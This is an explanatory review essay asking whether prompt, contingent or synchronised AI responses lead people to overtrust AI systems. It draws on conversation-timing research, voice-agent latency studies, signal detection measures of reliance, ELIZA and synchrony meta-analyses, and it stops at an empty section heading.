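# Does well-timed response make people overtrust AI?

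## What overtrust and responsive timing mean, and how they are measured

In conversation, people infer a lot from the timing of a reply. A prompt answer that fits what the last speaker said and keeps pace with the exchange usually comes from someone who was listening. Voice assistants, chatbots and robots can now produce much of the same timing, and researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction ask whether it leads people to trust these systems more than their reliability warrants. *Responsive timing* here covers promptness, contingency (the system's behavior depends on what the person has just done) and synchrony (the two parties' movements or rhythms line up in time).

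A case from a Northeastern University laboratory illustrates the error at issue. In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues (2018) gave 54 people written medical scenarios and asked them to work out what to do by questioning Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant. One scenario concerned a person who takes the opioid OxyContin for back pain and is going out for drinks. A participant explained this to Siri and asked how many drinks were allowed. Where an answer was expected, Siri said it had set an alarm, labeled with the back pain, for 10 p.m. The participant concluded that drinking was fine until then, a mistake that the internist and pharmacist who judged the outcomes said could at worst be fatal.

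Nothing in the reply was about alcohol. It seems to have passed for advice because it came right after a question and included a time of day. Bickmore and colleagues did not report how quickly Siri replied, though, so the case can't show that speed made the reply misleading. A slow reply to the same question might have been just as misleading. Testing this requires varying the timing while keeping the answer the same.

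### Trust, reliance and calibration

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on autopilots, ship navigation and industrial controllers. It defines trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that a system will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behavior, such as leaving the autopilot on or accepting an AI's answer without checking it. People often rely on systems they trust, but an operator may trust an automatic system and still not use it because there is no time to switch it on or doing so takes more effort than it saves.

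*Calibration* is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. *Overtrust* is poor calibration in which trust exceeds the system's capability, while distrust is trust that falls short of it. Lee and See's examples of misplaced reliance include the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose navigation system malfunctioned and whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. They also ask how specific a person's trust is. Someone with highly specific trust in Siri would trust it to set alarms but not to answer questions about opioids. The participant in the OxyContin case may have had a reasonable opinion of Siri in general and applied it to a question where it didn't hold.

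Overtrust means trusting a system more than its reliability warrants, so researchers can't measure it with a trust rating alone. A rating of 6 out of 7 may be about right for a system that answers correctly 98% of the time, but far too high for one that is right half the time.

Bickmore and colleagues' figures show how easily trust ratings can mislead. Participants gave Siri a median trust rating of 6 out of 7, Google Assistant 4 and Alexa 1. Siri also led to the most potentially harmful actions (27, against 20 for Google Assistant and 2 for Alexa), but it most often gave people something to act on, so these figures alone aren't clear evidence of overtrust in Siri. Among tasks that ended in some action, 27 of 100 with Siri could have caused harm, compared with 20 of 57, or about 35 percent, with Google Assistant. Google Assistant was therefore riskier per action than Siri despite its lower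 trust rating, though the numbers are small.

Ratings can also understate how much people rely on an AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss five reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for whichever answer the experimenters had assigned to it. For one group, it argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students saw the correct answer after each one. They rated this chatbot 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but on the fifth question it still persuaded them 61 percent of the time. That figure is somewhat less alarming than it sounds, because the experimenters had picked a question on which the student was unsure, they estimated the rate of switching by chance at about 40 percent, and for some students the chatbot was now arguing for the right answer. Even so,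 students who said they would hardly rely on the chatbot still relied on it quite a lot.

### The kinds of timing

"Response time" covers several different things in this literature, and a result about one need not carry over to another.

In speech, the usual measure is the *turn gap*, the silence between one speaker's turn and the next. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) puts the gap at around 200 milliseconds and the time needed to produce speech at over 600, so people must begin preparing a reply before the other person has finished. The average gap varies with language and method. A comparison of ten languages, summarized in *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, found a mean of 208 milliseconds for replies to yes-or-no questions, with means of about 7 in Japanese and about 469 in Danish. A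 newer estimate from 24 languages, cited in the review *Human turn-taking development*, is 59 milliseconds.

Voice agents still take much longer to reply than people do. Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026), in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, played the same recorded lines to three voice agents and timed the replies at the listener's end. The median wait for a reply with content was between 2.4 and 3.1 seconds, more than ten times the typical human gap. One of the agents, OpenAI's speech model GPT-Live, began answering after 0.8 seconds by its own timestamps, close to the figure OpenAI publishes. Most of the remaining wait was the audio's round trip through OpenAI's service. Callers experience the full wait, so it matters where an experimenter measures it. Popoca Moran and colleagues also timed the first sound separately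 from the first content, since a phrase like "one second..." ends the silence without answering anything.

Delays in text chat are measured in seconds, and a two-second wait that would be awkward on the phone is short for a chatbot. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, made people wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for a chatbot's first token (a word or piece of a word). The text then appeared at 25 tokens a second for everyone. This separates *response latency*, the time before the reply starts, from *streaming*, the piece-by-piece display of an answer as the model generates it. Older usability research, which Tan and colleagues review, set rough thresholds of 0.1 seconds for a response to feel immediate, 1 second for people to keep their train of thought and 10 seconds before their attention wanders.

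Contingency concerns what a reply depends on, not how soon it comes. *Low-Latency Turn-Taking via Context-Aware Preface Generation* (Okafuji, Inoue and Ohira, 2026) separates contingency from promptness in a field experiment that compared three versions of a direction-giving robot in a Japanese shopping mall. The first stayed silent until its full answer was ready, on average 2.45 seconds after the visitor stopped speaking. The second gave a stock phrase such as "I see" after 0.94 seconds, whatever the visitor had said. The third began after 1.15 seconds with a few words fitted to the request; for a visitor who wanted McDonald's, it might open with "The burger shop". The stock phrase is prompt without being contingent, and the fitted opening is meant to be both. The opening did not always fit, however. When one visitor asked where UNIQLO was, the robot asked whether the visitor was looking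 for something. Visitors' ratings did not differ significantly between the versions, but with 30 questionnaires for each, a modest difference could easily have gone undetected.

Contingency also breaks down when a system misinterprets a sound. Listeners produce *backchannels*, short signals such as "mm-hm" that mean only "go on". Two of the agents that Popoca Moran and colleagues tested, with their default settings, often mistook a backchannel for an answer. In 5 of their 30 calls, an "ok" spoken over the agent led to a recorded agreement on the freight price. GPT-Live, a *full-duplex* model that can listen and speak at the same time, never made this mistake in 15 calls. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live*, systems with the older turn-based design wait for silence and can mistake a brief pause for the end of a turn.

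Synchrony means keeping time together throughout an activity, as two people do when they carry a table. People also do this with machines. Tan and colleagues describe earlier work on *entrainment*, in which users matched their tempo to the system's and made more errors when very short waits rushed them.

| Kind of timing | Time scale | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Turn gap | About 0.2 seconds between people; often 2 to 3 seconds with a voice agent | A voice assistant starts speaking just after a question ends |
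| Wait for text | Seconds; 2 to 20 in Tan and colleagues' experiment | A chatbot shows nothing for a while, then begins its answer |
| Contingency | None of its own; what counts is the link to the last action | A robot asked for McDonald's begins with "The burger shop" |
| Synchrony | Fractions of a second, kept up throughout a movement | A robot holds out a cup as the person's hand arrives |
| Streaming | Hundredths of a second per piece, seconds for the whole | An answer fills the screen a word at a time |

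### Measuring overtrust

Trust ratings are the easiest measure to collect, and they are more useful when researchers also measure behavior. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors made a diagnosis, saw a simulated AI's diagnosis, revised their own if they wished, learned the correct answer and then rated their trust in the AI. Doctors whose trust was high going into a case accepted 26 percent of the AI's misdiagnoses, compared with 8 percent when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 percent otherwise. Ratings therefore predict reliance, and they seem to predict a general readiness to go along with the AI, whether it is right or wrong.

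Another common measure is agreement, the share of the AI's advice that people accept, but it doesn't account for whether the advice was correct. If a system is right 90 percent of the time and a user accepts 90 percent of its answers, the user may have caught every error or may have accepted answers more or less at random. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies of reliance on AI advice, makes this criticism of both agreement and switching (how often people change their answer after seeing the AI's).

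The most important measure of overtrust is therefore how often people accept wrong advice, which 13 of those 22 studies report. People who accept more wrong advice may just be accepting more advice overall, so researchers compare this rate with how often people accept right advice.

A person who accepts a wrong answer from an AI might have reached the same answer alone, in which case the AI changed nothing. Twenty of the 22 studies address this by having people answer first, then see the advice, then decide again. This design is somewhat less realistic, because someone who asks a voice assistant about OxyContin hasn't usually committed to an answer beforehand, and people who have committed to an answer tend to keep it.

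### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an AI gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. Users decide whether to accept each answer, once with prompt replies and once with slower ones.

| | Prompt replies | Slower replies |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 76 of 80 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 16 of 20 (80%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| All answers accepted | 92% | 82% |
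| Discrimination, d′ | 0.80 | 1.28 |
| Criterion, c | −1.24 | −0.64 |

The last two rows come from signal detection theory, a method for describing how people tell a signal from noise. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to AI advice by treating the acceptance of right advice as a "hit" and the acceptance of wrong advice as a "false alarm". Call the two rates H and F. The function z turns a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. Then:

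d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

With prompt replies, z(0.95) is 1.64 and z(0.80) is 0.84. Their difference, d′, is 0.80, and the negative of half their sum, c, is −1.24. With slower replies the two values are 1.28 and 0, so d′ is 1.28 and c is −0.64.

The criterion, c, measures how willing users are to accept advice, whatever its quality. A negative c means they lean toward accepting it, and a positive c means they lean toward rejecting it. d′ measures how well they tell right answers from wrong ones, and a value of zero means they can't tell them apart at all. Users can become more lenient without getting worse at telling right from wrong answers, just as a teacher can lower the pass mark and still rank the essays in the same order.

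In the example, prompt replies make users both more lenient and worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If prompt replies had only made users more lenient, leaving d′ at 1.28, users who accepted 95 percent of the right answers would have accepted about 64 percent of the wrong ones, or 13 of the 20. They actually accepted 16. Leniency therefore accounts for roughly three of the six extra errors that users accepted with prompt replies, and poorer discrimination accounts for the other three. A warning to be more careful might correct leniency, but poor discrimination calls for something that helps people spot the errors.

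A criterion of −1.24 does not by itself amount to overtrust. When an AI is right four times in five, it makes sense to lean toward accepting its answers, and a neutral criterion is best only if accepting a wrong answer is four times as bad as rejecting a right one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore defines over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes. The same tendency to accept answers could be fine for film recommendations but terrible for drug interactions.

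If users accept all 20 wrong answers, z becomes infinite. The standard fix is to add a half to the count and one to the total, giving 20.5 out of 21. A worse problem is that wrong answers are scarce. If the table recorded one person's 200 independent decisions, the gap in d′ would be 0.48 with a standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of about 0.52, so it could easily be due to chance. The gap in the criterion would be 0.60 with a standard error of about 0.26, which is fairly convincing. A small study of timing can therefore easily detect that people accept more answers but miss that they are worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

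Real users also don't always behave like the invented ones. Across ten datasets, Berger and colleagues found that people who had first disagreed with an AI switched to its advice in only 34 percent of cases when it was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a criterion of about +0.63, which means these people were poor at telling good advice from bad and, if anything, too stubborn. Timing that made them more accepting might have improved their decisions, because the AI was right 77 percent of the time.

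### Four views of what timing does

Researchers disagree about whether and how timing leads people to accept wrong answers. Some think people take a prompt and fitting reply as a sign that the system has understood them, and so credit it with more competence than it has. Others think people take a wait as a sign of thought or effort, which would lead them to overtrust slower systems instead. A third group argues that fast replies make people complacent by leaving them less time and less reason to check, without their inferring anything about the system. A fourth view is that timing matters little, and that people's reliance depends mainly on how well the system performs and the circumstances in which they use it.

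## The view that prompt, fitting replies are taken as signs of understanding

According to the first of the four views, people take a quick, fitting reply from a machine as a sign of understanding because they are used to doing so in human conversation. Between people this inference is usually right, because it's hard to give such a reply without listening. A machine can give one with much less understanding, so people who make the same inference credit it with more understanding than it has. Most of the evidence for this view comes from conversations between people.

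### Why a quick reply takes attention

Starting to say a word takes people about three times as long as the usual gap between speakers. Levinson and Torreira break down the roughly 600 milliseconds it takes to begin naming an object in a picture: 175 to decide what to say, 75 to find the word, 80 to recall its sounds, 125 to arrange them into syllables and 145 to prepare the movements of speech. Less common words can take up to 1,200 milliseconds, and a simple sentence about a picture takes about 1,500, according to figures collected in *Breathing for answering*.

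Even listeners with an answer ready would usually reply too late if they waited for silence. Consonants such as "p" and "t" contain silences of up to 180 milliseconds, so a listener needs about 200 milliseconds to tell that a speaker has stopped. Producing a single prepared vowel takes another 200, or 350 if the listener must choose between two prepared answers, which brings the total to about 550. Yet in the recordings Levinson and Torreira discuss, 70 to 82 percent of replies begin within 500 milliseconds. Most of the time, then, listeners must be predicting when the speaker will finish and preparing their reply before that point.

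To do this they have to follow what the speaker is saying. In one experiment that Levinson and Torreira review, Dutch listeners pressed a button when they expected a recorded speaker to finish. They did about as well when the researchers flattened the pitch of the voice, but much worse when the words were masked and the melody kept. Another experiment varied how early a quiz question gave away its answer. In "Which character, also called 007, appears in the famous movies?" the clue comes early, and the late version moved "also called 007" to the end. Brain recordings showed that people started to plan their answer within half a second of having enough information, even if the question still had a second to run.

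A reply after 200 milliseconds is therefore good evidence that a person was paying attention. Emma Templeton, a psychologist who has studied these gaps at Dartmouth College, said in PsyPost's *How fast you respond to someone during conversation is a signal* (2022) that people probably can't fake such speed, because it requires understanding their partner and anticipating where they are going. Biologists call a signal of this kind *honest* because it is hard to give without having the quality it indicates.

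Some direct evidence links quick replies to listening. West, Huston and colleagues (2025), in *High-quality listening behaviors linked to social connection between strangers*, recorded about 300 students in ten-minute conversations with a trained partner. They counted how often each student asked a follow-up question or showed they had taken in the partner's last remark. Students who did more of either also replied sooner. This is only a correlation, and the links were less consistent in a second study of small talk. The students' average gap was about one second, which is long enough to hurry or hesitate on purpose. The argument that nobody can fake a quick reply applies only to the very fastest replies, and many real conversations are slower.

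### Quick replies and feeling connected

Even if promptness is good evidence of attention, people might not use it. *Fast response times signal social connection in conversation* (Templeton, Chang and colleagues, 2022) reports three studies that tested whether they do.

In the first, 66 students had ten-minute conversations with up to ten others of the same gender, mostly strangers, for a total of 322 conversations. Afterwards they rated how much they had enjoyed each one, then watched the recording and moved a slider to show how connected they had felt at each moment. They enjoyed conversations more, and felt more connected, when the gaps were shorter. A conversation whose gaps were one standard deviation longer than average scored 0.28 standard deviations lower on connection. Within a conversation, students also felt more connected during quicker stretches, but the effect was only 0.03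 standard deviations.

The most useful result for this view is that a student's feeling of connection depended on how quickly the partner replied, and hardly at all on how quickly the student did. If lively conversations made everyone reply faster and feel more connected, the student's own speed should have predicted that feeling about as well as the partner's did, so the students seem to have been responding to something in their partner's behavior.

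In the second study, 22 of the students returned and each talked with three close friends. Friends rated nearly all of these conversations highly, so the ratings varied little from one conversation to the next. Within conversations, though, they again felt more connected when replies came faster.

These two studies can't show that quick replies cause the feeling, since people who get on well may simply reply faster. Templeton and colleagues suspect that each causes the other, so in their third study they edited the gaps. They took six clips of about 23 seconds, with an average gap of 279 milliseconds, and made one version with gaps a fifth as long and another with gaps twice as long. Then 450 people recruited online heard each clip in one of its three versions. The words and voices were identical, but listeners thought the speakers were more connected and enjoyed themselves more in the fast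 versions than in the originals. The slow versions scored lower than the originals on enjoyment, but not significantly lower on connection. The differences were less than ten points on a 100-point scale.

This is the clearest evidence that timing alone changes what people infer. But it comes from people overhearing polite conversations between students, and Templeton and colleagues note that a quick reply in an argument may mean that nobody is listening.

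Silence doesn't always count against a speaker either. The same group studied gaps of more than two seconds in *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends* (Templeton, Chang and colleagues, 2023). Strangers felt less connected as they entered such a gap, while friends felt more connected, and friends' gaps more often contained laughter. Someone talking to a voice assistant is probably more like a stranger than a friend. If so, the waits of 2.4 to 3.1 seconds that Popoca Moran and colleagues measured in voice agents are long enough to be awkward, and may often count against current voice agents.

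### Blaming the person for a slow line

Telephone delays are a good test of this view because the person at the other end has done nothing to cause them. Schoenenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Why are you so slow?*, added delays to calls between three people in one experiment and between two strangers in another. With delays of up to 1.2 seconds, callers rated the other person as less attentive, less extraverted and less conscientious, but didn't rate the quality of the connection any lower. An article in The Conversation about the research reports that callers also found the other person less friendly.

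A caller who hears a silence might think the other person is thinking, tired, distracted or a bit slow. A fault in the line doesn't easily come to mind, though callers are more likely to notice one if they also hear an echo of their own voice. Schoenenberg and colleagues expect that callers who know how fast the other person normally replies are also more likely to notice a fault.

But the delay also disrupts the conversation. Both callers start talking at once, each hears the other interrupt, and an "mm-hm" arrives in the middle of the wrong sentence. The callers were wrong about the cause, but the conversation they heard really had gone badly. The experiments therefore can't separate the effect of a silence from the effect of the confusion that follows it.

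*The Fragility of Intergroup Relations* (Pearson, West and colleagues, 2008) found that a delay can have opposite effects on different pairs of people. In the study, 72 pairs of students discussed the Iraq war or the 2004 US presidential election for six minutes over closed-circuit television. For some pairs, the equipment delayed picture and sound by one second, and none of the students said they suspected it. When a White student was paired with a Black or Latino student, the pair felt more anxious with the delay than without it, thought their partner was more anxious and less responsive, and were less interested in talking again. Pairs from the same group tended to feel less anxious with the delay, and they thought their partner was calmer.

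Pearson and colleagues had expected the delay to make no difference within groups, and the drop in the students' own anxiety was only marginally significant. Of the 43 same-group pairs, 34 were White, so the study also provides little evidence about conversations within minority groups. But it suggests that the meaning of a pause depends on what people expect, and that they may take it as a sign of awkwardness if they expect an awkward conversation, or as a sign that their partner is relaxed if they expect an easy one. If this carries over to AI, the same wait could hurt a chatbot with users who already doubt it but not with those who like it.

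### Slow answers and suspected lies

A delay after a question can also change how people understand the answer. Levinson and Torreira quote a caller who asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, hears nothing for two seconds, then answers their own question with "Probably not." *Why is responding quickly important in conversation?* (Corps, 2023) summarizes experiments in which listeners expected an immediate reply to be a yes and a delayed one to be a no.

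The largest set of experiments on this subject is about honesty. *Slow Lies* (Ziano and Wang, 2020) reports 14 experiments with 7,565 participants in total. In the first, people heard recordings of someone being asked whether they had liked a friend's cake or stolen money from their employer. The answers were always the same ("Yes I did" or "No I didn't"), and Ziano and Wang inserted silences of up to ten seconds before them. A one-second delay made no clear difference. A two-second delay lowered the speaker's sincerity rating by 0.4 points out of 7, and a five-second delay by 0.8, after which the effect leveled off.

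In the second experiment, participants watched a staged police interview in which a suspect denied a theft either immediately or after about five seconds. They judged the suspect guilty 40 percent of the time after the quick denial and 73 percent after the slow one.

People have some reason to distrust slow answers. Ziano and Wang cite laboratory and field research in which liars took longer to answer, probably because they had to hold back the truth and invent something else. Participants seemed to reason similarly. They gave the delay less weight when the answer made the speaker look bad, since few people need time to invent an embarrassing answer. They also gave it less weight when the question was about the distant past, which gives an honest person a reason to pause. Telling participants to ignore the delay also reduced its effect.

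This flexibility makes it harder to predict what people will infer about a machine. A user who thinks a chatbot needs time to work something out can attribute the wait to that, and may even take it as a good sign, as described in the second of the four views. Ziano and Wang's effect also appears only at delays of about two seconds, while Templeton and colleagues changed gaps by a fraction of a second. In both lines of research, people draw conclusions from timing, but the effect may not be the same.

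### Replies that come in the right place

The view also covers contingency, which infants respond to before they can talk. Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998), in *Whose gaze will infants follow?*, showed 12-month-olds a furry object that an experimenter operated by remote control. It beeped and flashed whenever some infants babbled or moved, but did so regardless of what the others did. The object then turned toward one side of the room. Infants tended to look the same way if it had responded to them, even when it had no face, but not if it had no face and hadn't responded to them.

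These infants apparently treated the object as something that could look at things. Following its turn is also arguably a very small act of reliance, because the infant uses the object as a guide to where something interesting might be. But contingency isn't always sufficient. In *Contingency is not enough* (Beier and Carey, 2014), infants and adults watched an object respond to someone else, and whether they treated it as an agent also depended on how that person behaved toward it.

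With adults, a reply can seem to fit even when its content is unrelated to the question. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel demonstrated this in *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967). He told ten students that they were trying out a new way of getting advice on personal problems. Each student described a problem over an intercom to a supposed counselor in another room, then asked ten yes-or-no questions. After each reply, the student disconnected the intercom and recorded a comment on the answer. The students did not know that Garfinkel had used a table of random numbers to choose the answers in advance.

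The students still took the answers as advice. One Jewish student, who was dating a non-Jewish woman, received an unexpected "no" and speculated that an outsider might see something about his father that he couldn't. When two answers contradicted each other, students supposed that the counselor had learned more in the meantime or that they had worded the question badly. Each answer followed a question and took the right form, and the students supplied the rest of its meaning. Garfinkel argued that people treat each reply as evidence of an underlying intention, then use that supposed intention to interpret the next reply.

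This demonstration is striking but limited. Garfinkel had no comparison group, didn't vary the timing and didn't test whether students acted on the advice. The students also believed they were talking to a counselor, which gave them good reason to look for sense in what they heard. They might have tried just as hard to make sense of a random answer that came by post a week later.

ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT and described in 1966, did something similar with a computer. It searched each typed sentence for keywords, matched the sentence to a template, swapped words such as "I" and "you", and put the result into a stock reply. If someone wrote that they were unhappy, it might ask how long they had been unhappy. If it found no keyword, it could return to something the person had said earlier or ask them to go on. Its replies depended only on the wording of what the person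 wrote.

Weizenbaum's best-known script for ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist, a role he chose because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing without losing credibility. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a purpose in asking, not that the therapist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum reported that some users were hard to convince that ELIZA wasn't human. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he added that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she used it.

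He also wrote that ELIZA showed how easy it was to create "the illusion of understanding, hence perhaps of judgment deserving of credibility". There is good anecdotal evidence for the illusion of understanding. The step from there to credibility was a guess, as he signalled with "perhaps", and ELIZA was badly suited to testing it because the program mostly asked questions and made few claims that anyone could wrongly believe. Its users also typed at a terminal, so a 200-millisecond gap between turns can't explain why they were impressed.

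### Nods on a timer

A more recent experiment tested backchannels, such as nodding and saying "mhm". West and colleagues consider these weaker evidence of listening than a follow-up question, because people use them when they are only pretending to listen. Gedeus, Good and colleagues (2026), in *TANDE*, built an animated avatar designed to fake them. Thirty-six people aged 18 to 25 talked with it about stressful events in their lives, while an OpenAI language model wrote its replies. While the person spoke, the avatar kept still in one version, nodded in the second, and nodded and said "mhm" in the third. A timer triggered these signals about eight times a minute, with some random variation, regardless of what the person said.

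Each participant tried all three versions, and ratings of rapport, empathy and engagement didn't differ significantly between them. The still avatar even scored slightly higher on rapport and engagement. This counts against a simple version of the view, in which any sign of listening makes people feel understood. But the sample was small, at 36 people, and the avatar's spoken replies were written to acknowledge the person's feelings in every version. Gedeus and colleagues favor the explanation that someone who has just heard a fitting reply may not need a nod as well.

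Participants' comments suggest that some of them took the timer-driven responses as signs of understanding. Twenty-five of the 36 spoke well of the nodding. One said the avatar had "nodded during key emotional moments", although it could not choose those moments. Like Garfinkel's students, this person seems to have found meaning in signals that came at a suitable time only by chance. Another said that the sounds made the avatar seem trustworthy and made it seem to be actually listening.

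But fifteen participants disliked the "mhm" or had mixed feelings about it, often because it felt unnatural or interrupted them. One said it made the avatar seem more synthetic, "since I knew this wasn't honest feedback". Fourteen participants preferred nodding alone, 12 preferred the still avatar and 8 preferred nodding with sounds. So people may discount a signal of listening when they know that a machine is producing it, or when it comes at the wrong time. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, because it had no version in which the signals matched what the person was saying.

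### From understanding to reliability

The main objection to this view is that almost none of these studies measured reliability. Templeton and colleagues asked about connection and enjoyment, Schoenenberg and colleagues about personality, and Pearson and colleagues about anxiety and interest, while the infant experiments tested for signs of agency. A person can feel close to a friend who listens well and still not ask that friend about drug interactions. The avatar experiment involved an AI, but it gave participants no advice to accept or reject.

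*Slow Lies* comes closest, since people who think a speaker is lying won't rely on what the speaker says. But to rely on someone's word, people must also think the speaker knows the subject. Ziano and Wang's participants judged only honesty, and a sincere speaker can still be wrong. The experiments show that a pause made people more willing to reject a denial, which is a change in the criterion. Because they didn't compare guilty suspects with innocent ones, they can't show whether the pause made people worse at telling true denials from false ones.

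Even between people, a prompt reply isn't necessarily a better one. The review *Timing in Conversation* notes that people reply quickly even though this makes their speech less fluent and less well formed, and it treats why they do so as an open question. A listener who starts planning an answer halfway through a question may also guess the rest of it wrongly.

Defenders of the view can answer that understanding a question is usually necessary for answering it correctly, so evidence of understanding is also evidence of reliability. This is true, but a prompt reply is weaker evidence of reliability than of understanding. Suppose that half the people someone asks have understood the question, and that they are three times as likely as the rest to reply at once. A prompt reply then raises the chance that a person understood from 50 to 75 percent. If people who understood are right 80 percent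 of the time and the rest 40 percent, the prompt reply raises the chance of a right answer only from 60 to 70 percent.

Now suppose that a machine with the same rates of understanding and accuracy always replies at once. Its promptness carries no information, so the chance that its answer is right stays at 60 percent. A user who judges it by the rule that works for people will put that chance at 70 percent, which is slight overtrust. The error is much larger if the user believes the machine understood the question and concludes that its answer must therefore be right. Weizenbaum worried about this inference, and the research on human conversation doesn't show how often people make it.

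## The case from joint action: moving and working in time with a robot

People also keep time with each other without speaking, such as when they row, dance or carry furniture. Some psychologists think that moving together makes people like and trust each other more. If the same holds for machines, a robot that moves in time with a person could gain that person's trust without speaking, and perhaps without the person asking whether it understands anything.

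### How two people coordinate

In *Joint action*, Sebanz, Bekkering and Knoblich (2006) define the term as a social interaction in which people coordinate their actions in space and time to change their environment. Two people carrying a table through a doorway are an example. The paper proposes mechanisms that let people share representations, predict actions and combine the predicted effects of their own and others' actions. Each carrier has to keep the other's job in mind, foresee when the other will slow down or turn, and work out how their combined movements will affect the table, which will tilt if one end rises faster than the other.

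People moving together also have to correct their timing as they go. Suppose two drummers are playing the same beat and one is 40 milliseconds ahead. If each corrects half of the gap, they meet on the next beat, but if each corrects all of it, the drummer who was ahead ends up 40 milliseconds behind. Each drummer has to allow for what the other is about to do, not just react. Good timing in a shared movement is therefore evidence of attention to a partner, much as a quick reply is in conversation.

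### Why coordination might lead to trust

One explanation is that moving in time blurs the line between self and partner. Rennung and Göritz (2016), in *Prosocial Consequences of Interpersonal Synchrony*, illustrate this with clapping. Someone who decides to clap, and at once sees and feels hands clapping, concludes that the hands are their own. If a partner claps at the same moment, the partner's hands also do what the person planned. This makes it harder to tell the two people's movements apart, and the person may begin to treat the partner as partly an extension of themselves. Most people think well of themselves and favor their own interests, so they think better of the partner too and treat the partner more generously.

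Support for this explanation is mixed. Researchers usually measure the blurring by asking people to choose among pairs of circles that overlap to different degrees. According to *Syncing online*, a study with virtual agents, the overlap people chose accounted for the link between synchrony and bonding in some experiments but not in others.

Another explanation is that coordination gives people evidence about a partner. Romero-Naranjo (2026), in *Beyond unison*, argues that players in an ensemble learn who is reliable by noticing who holds their part when a neighbor slips or the tempo shifts. They may take this steadiness as a sign of commitment, because following the neighbor's mistake would have been easier. If so, they should later cooperate more with the steady players than with the others, whereas blurring should make them favor the whole group equally. Nobody has run the experiment that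 would decide between the two explanations, and Romero-Naranjo calls the step from a steady beat to commitment conjectural.

The explanations differ on whether the resulting trust is reasonable. If it comes from a blurred sense of self and other, it has nothing to do with how reliable the partner is. But trust in someone who kept to their part under pressure is at least partly earned, and it may be quite accurate for similar tasks. In one experiment that Rennung and Göritz review, pairs who had moved in synchrony did better at a later cooperative task, apparently because they had become more sensitive to each other's movements.

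People can easily trust a robot too much, even when their trust is based on evidence. A robot's good timing shows that its sensors and motors work. That is a fair reason to expect a smooth handover, but not to expect that the robot has picked up the right bottle of pills. Steady timing isn't a sign of commitment either, because a robot running on a fixed clock would keep doing its part through any disturbance, including one that should make it stop.

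### Experiments with people

Hove and Risen (2009) used a metronome and finger tapping to test synchrony. Students tapped in time with an experimenter, tapped out of time with the experimenter, or didn't tap with a partner. *A Narrative Review Examining the Utility of Interpersonal Synchrony* reports that in the first experiment, with 44 students, those who tapped more in time with the experimenter liked the experimenter more. The result held in a second experiment, with 74 students, that accounted for how much they had liked the experimenter beforehand.

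In another well-known experiment from the same year, Wiltermuth and Heath had small groups walk around a university campus for seven minutes, either in step or normally. People who had walked in step felt more connected and similar to their companions, felt more like part of a team, and trusted their companions more, but they weren't any happier. Only 30 people took part, and the overall effect was smaller in each of the pair's two larger experiments, which had 96 and 105 people.

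Launay, Dean and Bailes (2013) came closest to the situation with a machine. Their participants tapped along with computer-produced sounds that seemed to come from another person. Those who felt they had been in sync trusted the supposed partner more. However, success at the task predicted trust about as well as the feeling of synchrony did, so people may have trusted the partner just because the task had gone well. Rennung and Göritz put the effect at 1.08 standard deviations, which is very large, but with 38 participants the plausible range is 0.34 to 1.82.

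Rennung and Göritz combined 60 such experiments, half of which had 48 participants or fewer. On average, people who had moved in synchrony scored 0.48 standard deviations higher than the comparison group (Hedges' *g*). This means a randomly chosen person from the synchrony group would score higher than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if synchrony had no effect. A later meta-analysis of 42 studies with 4,327 people by Mogan, Fischer and Bulbulia (2017) also found a medium-sized effect on helpful and cooperative behavior.

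In Rennung and Göritz's analysis, synchrony did better than moving out of time or doing nothing, but had no clear advantage over other kinds of interaction. Some of the benefit may come from doing something together. If so, a robot could provide that part without keeping perfect time.

Rennung and Göritz also separated the experiments by whether the experimenter was out of the room or *blinded*, meaning unaware of the hypothesis or of which group a participant was in. The table gives the average effect, with the number of experiments in brackets.

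| | Blinded | Not blinded | Not clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes, such as liking, closeness and trust | 0.31 (11) | 0.60 (27) | 0.29 (10) |
| Behavior, such as cooperation and helping | 0.07 (9) | 0.63 (17) | 0.44 (9) |

When experimenters are blinded, the effect on attitudes falls by about half and the effect on behavior falls to 0.07, close to zero. That estimate comes from nine experiments, and its plausible range of −0.19 to 0.33 leaves room for a modest effect. But overtrust shows up in behavior, and the evidence for an effect on behavior is weakest in the best-controlled experiments.

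Cooperation and helping are also quite different from accepting a wrong answer. The closest outcome in the meta-analysis is conformity, a readiness to go along with others, which five of the 60 experiments measured. Three found more conformity after synchrony. The other two found somewhat less, though neither result was clearly different from zero. One of those two was the only experiment of the five with a blinded experimenter.

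### Could expectations explain the results?

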